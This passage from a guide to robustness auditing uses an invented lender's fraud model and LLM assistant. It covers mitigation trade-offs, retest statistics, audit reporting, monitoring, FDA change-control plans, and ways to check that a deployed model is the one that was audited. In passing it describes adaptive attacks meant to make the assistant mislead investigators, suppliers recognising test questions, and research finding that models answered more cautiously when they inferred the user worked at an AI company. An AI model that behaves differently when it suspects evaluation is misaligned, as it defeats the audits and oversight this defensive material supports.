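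Adversarial training addresses the attack most directly, but it is the only mitigation that loses money. It catches 9.5 more adapted frauds but misses eight more ordinary ones, so it costs €20,000 and prevents €3,000 of losses. It would pay for itself only if more than about 35% of fraudsters adapted.

Retraining and verification work better together. Verification is worth €8,000 a month by itself and €11,500 a month when added to retraining. A retrained model recognises more frauds, and without verification a quarter of those could still get through after a few edits. An auditor who evaluated each remedy separately would underestimate this combination. Other combinations can gain less than the total of their separate gains, for example if two remedies catch the same frauds.

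With 20% of fraudsters adapting, the combination gains the most money and is also the only option that brings recall above the 80% in the lender's claim. If only 5% adapt, the two aims conflict:

| Option | Overall recall if 5% adapt | Net monthly gain if 5% adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 79.99% | €54,125 |
| Retraining and verification | 80.9% | €38,250 |

Retraining alone now gains €15,875 more, but it falls just short of the claim. The auditor shouldn't call it a pass, even though no realistic test could distinguish 79.99% from 80%, because the parties fixed the criterion in advance. The auditor's job is to tell the lender and the bank what meeting the claim costs. They can renegotiate it if they think verification costs too much for less than one extra point of recall.

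Adding verification to retraining costs €25,000, and the additional frauds it catches are worth more than that if more than about 13.7% of fraudsters adapt. The recommendation therefore depends on this share, which nobody has measured. The auditor should try to narrow it down before spending more time on the costs. Investigators could find out the true incomes and jobs of applicants in confirmed fraud cases, then run the model again with the true answers. If it flags many frauds that it originally passed, adaptation is common. Some of these applicants may have lied without thinking about the model, but their lies still got past it.

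If the share of fraudsters who adapt remains uncertain, the auditor can compare the cost of each mistake. Choosing retraining alone when 20% adapt forgoes €11,500 a month, and choosing the combination when 5% adapt wastes €15,875, so the decision is close on money alone. The combination better supports the claim, because it stays at or above 80% until half of all fraudsters adapt, while retraining alone falls below 80% once about 5% do. The share may also rise after retraining, since fraudsters whose usual applications stop working have a reason to try new answers.

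The lender can start retraining immediately, because it is worth doing under either estimate. The auditor would also recommend adding verification, unless the investigators find that very few fraudsters adapt.

### Side effects on honest applicants

The comparison so far counts only frauds and direct costs. Owotogbe and colleagues ask auditors to measure the other properties a mitigation might affect, both before and after applying it, and to state how any loss affects the conclusion.

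Retraining could treat some honest applicants worse without changing the overall false-alarm rate. Of the lender's 49,500 legitimate applications, 19,800 come from people with short credit histories. Suppose the new model flags 5% of these and 1.67% of the rest. That makes 990 and 495 false alarms, or 1,485 in total, so the overall rate is still 3%. But honest applicants with short histories are now three times as likely as other honest applicants to face a manual check. Young people and recent immigrants often have short histories, so the auditor should report false alarms by group and check whether the difference is lawful.

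Verification intrudes on applicants' privacy. With the retrained model, it catches about 18 more frauds a month if 20% of fraudsters adapt, but the lender has to check the bank or employment records of nearly 50,000 honest applicants, or about 2,700 for each additional fraud. The lender could instead verify only applications that pass but would fail with less favourable answers in the three fields. The auditor can count these by running the model on copies with those answers changed. The lender would have to keep this rule secret, or fraudsters would learn which answers avoid a check.

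Delay can reverse the financial result. Suppose verification adds a day to each application and the lender loses €100 in profit whenever an honest customer goes elsewhere. If 115 customers left each month, just 0.23% of honest applicants, the €11,500 advantage of adding verification would disappear. Self-employed people would probably wait longest. A short trial on a random share of applications would show how many people give up.

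### How far an auditor should design the remedy

Only one respondent in the survey by Owotogbe and colleagues warned against confusing auditing with engineering, but the concern is reasonable. An auditor who designs a remedy has a stake in its success and may judge it too kindly, even if they aren't selling it. The auditor also knows less than the developers about the lender's software, staff and budget, and the lender has to live with the result.

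Auditors also have good reason to give specific advice. *The argument for holistic AI audits* treats recommendations as part of the auditor's job and bases the remedy on the root cause. For example, if a hiring model is biased because its training data are unrepresentative, the developers can retrain it on a more balanced sample. In the survey, 76% of respondents agreed that audits need actionable guidance, and the final list of requirements includes the choice of mitigations in that guidance.

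Vague advice can lose a client money. If the auditor told the invented lender only to "improve robustness against manipulated applications", its developers might reasonably choose adversarial training and lose €17,000 a month. The auditor can already tell from the test results and the threat model that this is a poor choice.

The auditor can reasonably specify the result and compare ways of reaching it, while the developers design the change. For example, the auditor could write that the system should catch at least 79% of frauds by people who alter these three fields and have ten tries, while flagging at most 3% of legitimate applications. The auditor could add that retraining with external verification is the best option examined, and state the assumptions about costs and how fraudsters would adapt. The lender would still choose the training method, the company that verifies incomes and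 the rules for self-employed applicants.

Owotogbe and colleagues also want organisations to settle who decides on corrective action and who approves continued use of a system with an unsolved problem. At the invented lender, the managers make those decisions. They may have good reasons to reject the auditor's first choice, for example because the verification company can't handle 50,000 applications a month. The auditor should then calculate how their alternative would affect recall and honest applicants, but leave its design to the managers.

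## Retesting, reporting and deciding when a new audit is due

Suppose the invented lender accepts the auditor's recommendation. It starts using the retrained model immediately, but the company that will verify incomes and jobs needs several months to connect its systems. The auditor can therefore retest only the retrained model for now. Owotogbe and colleagues want auditors to retest each problem after corrective action.

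### Designing the retest

The auditor starts by repeating the test that the old model failed, in which it missed 52 of 200 frauds. If the new model still misses most of those 52, the repair hasn't worked. Catching them is much weaker evidence that it has, because the developers may have retrained the model on the same frauds.

The main retest therefore needs frauds that the developers have never seen. Ideally, these come from applications submitted after the newest ones in the training data, and the auditor allows as much time as in the first test for missed frauds to be discovered. A quicker option is to set aside a random share of recent frauds before retraining starts, but this can't show how well the model detects tricks that fraudsters invented later.

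Testers should retest defences against attack with adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around the defence. Once the lender verifies incomes, typing in a false one will always fail, so testers should forge payslips, register a company to pose as the employer, or claim to be self-employed if that avoids the check. They should also apply while the verification service is down, to see whether the software lets unverified applications through. If the lender's assistant can no longer mark applications as checked, testers should try to make it mislead investigators instead.

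The auditor also has to check that the repair hasn't made anything else worse, such as recall on older frauds or false alarms among particular groups of honest applicants. Finding no statistically significant loss isn't enough, since a large loss can go undetected in a small sample. The auditor can address this with a non-inferiority test, in which the parties agree beforehand on the largest loss they would tolerate (the margin). The new version passes only if the confidence interval for the change rules out a larger loss.

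Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, used such a test on an update to Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease from CT scans. They ran the old and new versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Recall rose from 41.0% to 44.6%, with a 95% interval for the change of −1.2 to +9.1 percentage points. This didn't show that the new version was better, but it ruled out a loss of more than 10 points, the margin they had fixed in advance.

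That margin is generous for a system that finds 41% of cases, because a new version could miss nearly a quarter of the patients the old one found and still fall within it. The maker had also used the same 300 patients to validate the first version, so they were not fresh data.

### What 324 frauds out of 400 can show

For the invented lender's retest, the auditor draws 400 new frauds at random. The retrained model catches 324 of them, or 81%, while flagging 3% of legitimate applications. The 95% Wilson interval runs from 76.9% to 84.5%. The first test refuted the lender's claim because its whole interval lay below 80%. The retest interval includes 80%, so it neither refutes nor establishes the claim. Catching at least 336 frauds would have meant "shown to pass", and catching 304 or fewer would have meant "shown to fail".

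More data would help only slowly, because 81% is close to 80%. If the model kept catching 81% of frauds, the lower end of the interval would reach 80% after about 5,900 confirmed frauds by the simple formula, or about 6,150 by Wilson's. The lender would need roughly a year to collect that many. Even then, a model with a true recall of 81% would have only about an even chance of passing, since about half of all samples would show a recall slightly below 81%. Fraudsters would probably also have changed their methods by then.

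The auditor also shouldn't recalculate the interval every month and stop as soon as the whole interval is above 80%. Like ordering several audits, this gives a model more chances to pass. A model with a true recall of exactly 80% would have about a 10% chance of passing over 12 monthly checks on the accumulating data, compared with 2.5% for a single check. The parties should agree on the number of checks in advance and use a stricter limit for each.

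It is much easier to show that the new model is better than the old one. Suppose the auditor runs both on the same 400 frauds and the old model catches 296 (74%). The new model catches 48 that the old one missed and misses 20 that the old one caught. If the models were equally good, these 68 disagreements would split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur only about once in 1,000 tests. The repair has almost certainly helped, though perhaps not enough to meet the claim. Investigators should also examine the 20 newly missed frauds, which may share an old method of fraud.

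The auditor's wording has to reflect these differences.

| Wording | Does the retest justify it? |
|---|---|
| "The model caught 324 of 400 recent frauds (81%, 95% interval 76.9% to 84.5%)" | Yes |
| "The retest neither refutes nor establishes the claim of at least 80%" | Yes |
| "The retrained model catches more fraud than the old one" | Yes, if the auditor ran both on the same frauds |
| "The claim passes under the agreed rule, which accepts undecided results" | Only if the parties chose that rule before testing |
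| "The model catches at least 80% of frauds" | No |

The lender might prefer a weaker claim that the data support, such as a recall of at least 76%. That would describe the result accurately, but the lender would have chosen the figure after seeing the data, and the bank may still insist on 80%.

### What the auditor's report has to contain

Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a written record of the claim, methods, evidence, findings, limitations, unresolved problems and follow-up. They also want it to identify the system, model, data and test conditions to which the conclusion applies. For the invented lender, the main entries might be:

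| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version tested | The retrained model, its threshold and the software that prepares its inputs, with dates |
| Conditions | Applications from the stated months, with 3% false alarms, plus the listed attacks |
| Access | A copy of the system, the training data and the fraud records, but not the credit bureau's systems |
| Methods | How the auditor drew the samples, counted frauds and chose attacks, with ten tries per fraud |
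| Failures | Before the repair, 74% recall on recent frauds and 55.5% under attack |
| Not tested | Fraud by staff, stolen identities and slow manipulation of the training data |
| Mitigations verified | Retraining improved recall, but the 80% claim remains undecided |
| Mitigations not verified | Checks on incomes and jobs, which are not yet in use |
| Residual risk | About 115 missed frauds a month if a fifth of fraudsters adapt |
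| Accepted by | A named manager, with the date and an expiry date |

The estimate of 115 missed frauds assumes that a quarter of the frauds the new model catches would still get through after a few edits, as with the old model. At €2,000 each, those 115 frauds would cost about €230,000 a month. The bank bears most of that loss, so the acceptance should require the bank's agreement as well as a signature from the lender's manager. It should expire when verification is due to start. Otherwise, the lender could postpone verification indefinitely.

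Another auditor should be able to repeat the tests. The Frontier Model Forum notes that this can require a nearly identical version of the model and full documentation, from the exact prompts to the scoring rules, which is often hard to get. The auditor of the lender's assistant should therefore record every prompt and setting. The auditor should put working attacks in a confidential annex for the lender and the next auditor.

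Companies and auditors also disagree about who may remove material before publication. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies and giving the evaluators the right to publish their findings. Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings merely because they were unfavourable. Krywko quotes two critics in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks reserving the right to redact defeats the purpose. Lilian Edwards, a law professor, expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question". At a minimum, the auditor should be able to mark each redaction and state whether the missing material affects the conclusion.

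Full reports of commercial robustness audits are rarely public, and the published case studies contain few or no figures, so academic audits offer a better comparison. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) audited "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known language models without documenting its source. They found that 187 academic papers had used 17 such services, and tested eight models from each of three services.

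Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly answered 83.82% of questions on a medical benchmark through Google's own service, but only about 37% through the shadow services. Of the 24 models tested, 11 failed a fingerprint check, which compares a model's answers with those typical of known models. Another three differed substantially from the official versions.

Zhang and colleagues describe their access, methods and limits clearly. They do not extend their detailed findings to the other 14 services, and they note that a fingerprint match is evidence of a model's identity but doesn't prove it. Because no client commissioned the audit, their report has no retest and nobody accepts the residual risk, but there was also no client who could stop them from publishing it.

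### Monitoring after the audit

An audit covers a limited period, so the invented lender has to keep checking its model afterwards. Owotogbe and colleagues want an auditor to be able to reconstruct a failure from logs that include inputs, outputs, model versions, settings and alerts. The lender should record each application as the model received it, the score, the threshold, the model version, the staff's decision and whether the loan later proved fraudulent. It should keep these records for longer than it takes to discover fraud. If the lender takes 18 months to notice edited applications but deletes its logs after 12, nobody will be able to find out which edited answers got past the model.

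The lender also has to choose which changes trigger an alert. With 81% recall, its model should flag about 1,890 applications a month, with a standard deviation of about 43. An alert set at three standard deviations from the average (below 1,762 or above 2,018) would go off by chance about once in 30 years. It would detect a broken data feed that doubled the number of flags, but not the main failure the auditor found. If recall fell from 81% back to 74%, the model would flag only 35 fewer applications a month, less than one standard deviation.

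The lender therefore needs another alert based on confirmed frauds. With 500 frauds a month and a true recall of 81%, measured recall has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points, so an alert set at 77% would go off by chance about once in seven years. If true recall fell to 74%, the alert would have a 94% chance of going off for the first month affected. But missed frauds come to light late, so the warning might arrive six months afterwards.

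Too many alerts are also a problem. If the lender monitored 40 inputs and set each alert at two standard deviations, chance alone would cause nearly two alerts a month, and staff would soon ignore them. At three standard deviations, chance would cause about one alert every nine months. The lender should test its alert limits on past data before using them.

Owotogbe and colleagues want someone to check each automated alert before treating it as evidence that robustness has declined. At the lender, staff could repeat the calculation, compare the figure with the same month last year and inspect a sample of records, then write down what they found and who closed the alert. If one alert keeps proving false, the lender can change the alert's limit, but should record the reason and tell the bank, because it could otherwise easily loosen the limit to make a bad month look acceptable.

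A confirmed alert should lead to an action the parties chose in advance, such as pausing the system or returning to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier version helps if an update caused the problem, but not if fraudsters have changed their methods.

### Changes that void the result

Owotogbe and colleagues ask for a new assessment at planned intervals and after important changes to the model, its use, its defences or the known methods of attack. After a change, the auditor has to work out which earlier conclusions it affects, since few changes invalidate all of them.

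| Change at the invented lender | What no longer holds | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| The developers retrain the model | All test results for the fraud model | Repeats the shift, attack and side-effect tests |
| The lender moves the threshold | Recall and false-alarm figures, including those under attack | Recalculates them from logged scores and repeats the attack test |
| The lender switches credit bureaus | Results that depend on credit records | Checks the new data, then repeats the recall and fault tests |
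| The lender starts lending to small businesses | The overall recall figure | Agrees on a claim for businesses and tests it |
| Investigators discover a new trick | The attack results | Repeats the attack test with the new trick |
| The supplier updates the assistant's language model | All results for the assistant | Repeats all four kinds of test |

Changes in outside components are easy to overlook. Owotogbe and colleagues suggest using a software bill of materials, which lists the components a system depends on, and an AI version that also covers models and datasets. The auditor can use these lists to see which results depend on a component that has changed.

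The parties should also give the result an expiry date, because fraudsters can change their methods while everything at the lender stays the same.

### Approving later changes in advance

If every retraining voids the result, a lender that retrains its model each quarter needs four new audits a year. US regulators have found a way to reduce this burden for medical devices. Significant changes to a device normally need fresh authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a manufacturer can ask the agency to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. It can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides the plan into three parts, which the August 2025 version keeps:

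- The description of modifications lists the planned changes, such as retraining on new data or accepting scans from another make of machine. FDA recommends a small number of specific changes, and they have to stay within the device's intended use.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria in advance and keeps test data separate from training data.
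- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

The plan doesn't cover an update that fails its tests. According to Ballard Spahr (2025), a law firm, manufacturers must follow the plan exactly, and changes outside it still need a new submission. The FDA can take legal action, including seizure, against devices that deviate from their plans. Manufacturers must also tell users about updates in the way the plan specifies.

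The plan saves time because the manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the records, and FDA doesn't review the results before each release. Its main weakness is that the manufacturer has an interest in passing its own tests. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) found such plans for only 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%), and 15 of the 28 were in radiology.

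Fibresolve's maker used such a plan for its update, which added the patient's age, sex and lung capacity to the CT scan. The software uses the old model when these data are missing, as they were for 29 of the 300 patients. As the plan required, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues compared the new version with the one the FDA first authorised. If each update only had to score within two points of the one before, five updates could lose ten points without any failing.

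The invented lender and the bank could write a similar plan into their contract. The plan might let the lender retrain the model on newer applications with the same inputs, provided the new model meets agreed limits on recall and false alarms when tested on at least 400 new frauds that the auditor has selected. Adding a new data source would still require an audit unless the plan described it. The lender would also need to keep monitoring its model, because the plan covers only changes the lender makes.

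### Checking that the audited version is the one in use

The system in use can differ from the audited one by accident or by design. An engineer might restore an old file after a crash, or the lender might show the auditor its best model but use a cheaper one. A dishonest company may change only its answers to the auditor's questions. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) calculates the minimum number of answers a company would have to change to pass a black-box fairness audit and proposes a protocol to stop it from tailoring its answers to the test.

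Recall is also easy to manipulate. In the first test, the invented lender could have turned "shown to fail" into "undecided" by changing one answer, and into "shown to pass" by changing 24.

For the fraud model, the auditor can run the audited copy on last month's logged applications and compare its scores with the logged ones. If the lender used the same model and software throughout, all 50,000 should match. The auditor should also submit a few test applications to confirm that the log records them correctly. To check whether anyone has altered the audited copy since the test, the auditor can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file.

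The assistant is harder to check because its language model runs on a supplier's computers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several ways a supplier could substitute a cheaper model. The supplier could use a compressed version, send only some requests to another model, or recognise test questions and use the promised model only for those.

Suppliers make some changes for innocent reasons. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) notes that they replace hardware and software or modify a model to block new attacks, even when they offer it under a fixed version name. The supplier's standing instructions to the model can also change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites three incidents in 2025 in which rogue employees or bad updates altered the instructions for Grok, the chatbot on X.

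Researchers can now detect very small changes to a model. Some suppliers reveal log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word or word fragment. *Log Probability Tracking* uses them to detect even a single step of further training. However, only 23% of the services it could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many suppliers, returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection* needs only the model's text. It finds inputs that produce different outputs when repeated, then checks regularly whether the mix of outputs has changed. In the paper's tests, this was about as accurate as methods that use log probabilities, and cost one-thirtieth as much as the next-best text-only method.

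Detecting a change doesn't show whether it is harmful or dishonest. *CertClaim* (2026), a paper on services that sell coding agents, finds that existing checks either accuse honest suppliers who have made permitted changes or miss models derived from the advertised one. Allowing larger differences doesn't solve both problems. If the auditor detects a change in the lender's assistant, they should therefore repeat the tests, but not treat the change as evidence of fraud by the supplier.

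Partial substitution is particularly hard to detect. If a supplier sends 10% of requests to a cheaper model, only about 20 answers in a sample of 200 come from the substitute. A legitimate change of settings affects all the answers together, so *API-TAIL* (2026) checks for individual answers that remain unusual for the advertised model under any legitimate settings, which suggest a substitute. The paper's tests covered 143,955 responses from real services.

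*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that such checks can fail if the supplier recognises unusual test questions. They can also fail if the model adapts to the person asking. Krywko reports that Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, found that leading models answered more cautiously when they inferred that the user worked at an AI company, though the effects were small on average.

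The lender's auditor should therefore test the assistant through an ordinary investigator's account, with questions and documents like those investigators use. Passing an identity check in one period doesn't show that the service will keep using the same model, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The lender could run an inexpensive change test every week and require the supplier by contract to announce updates.
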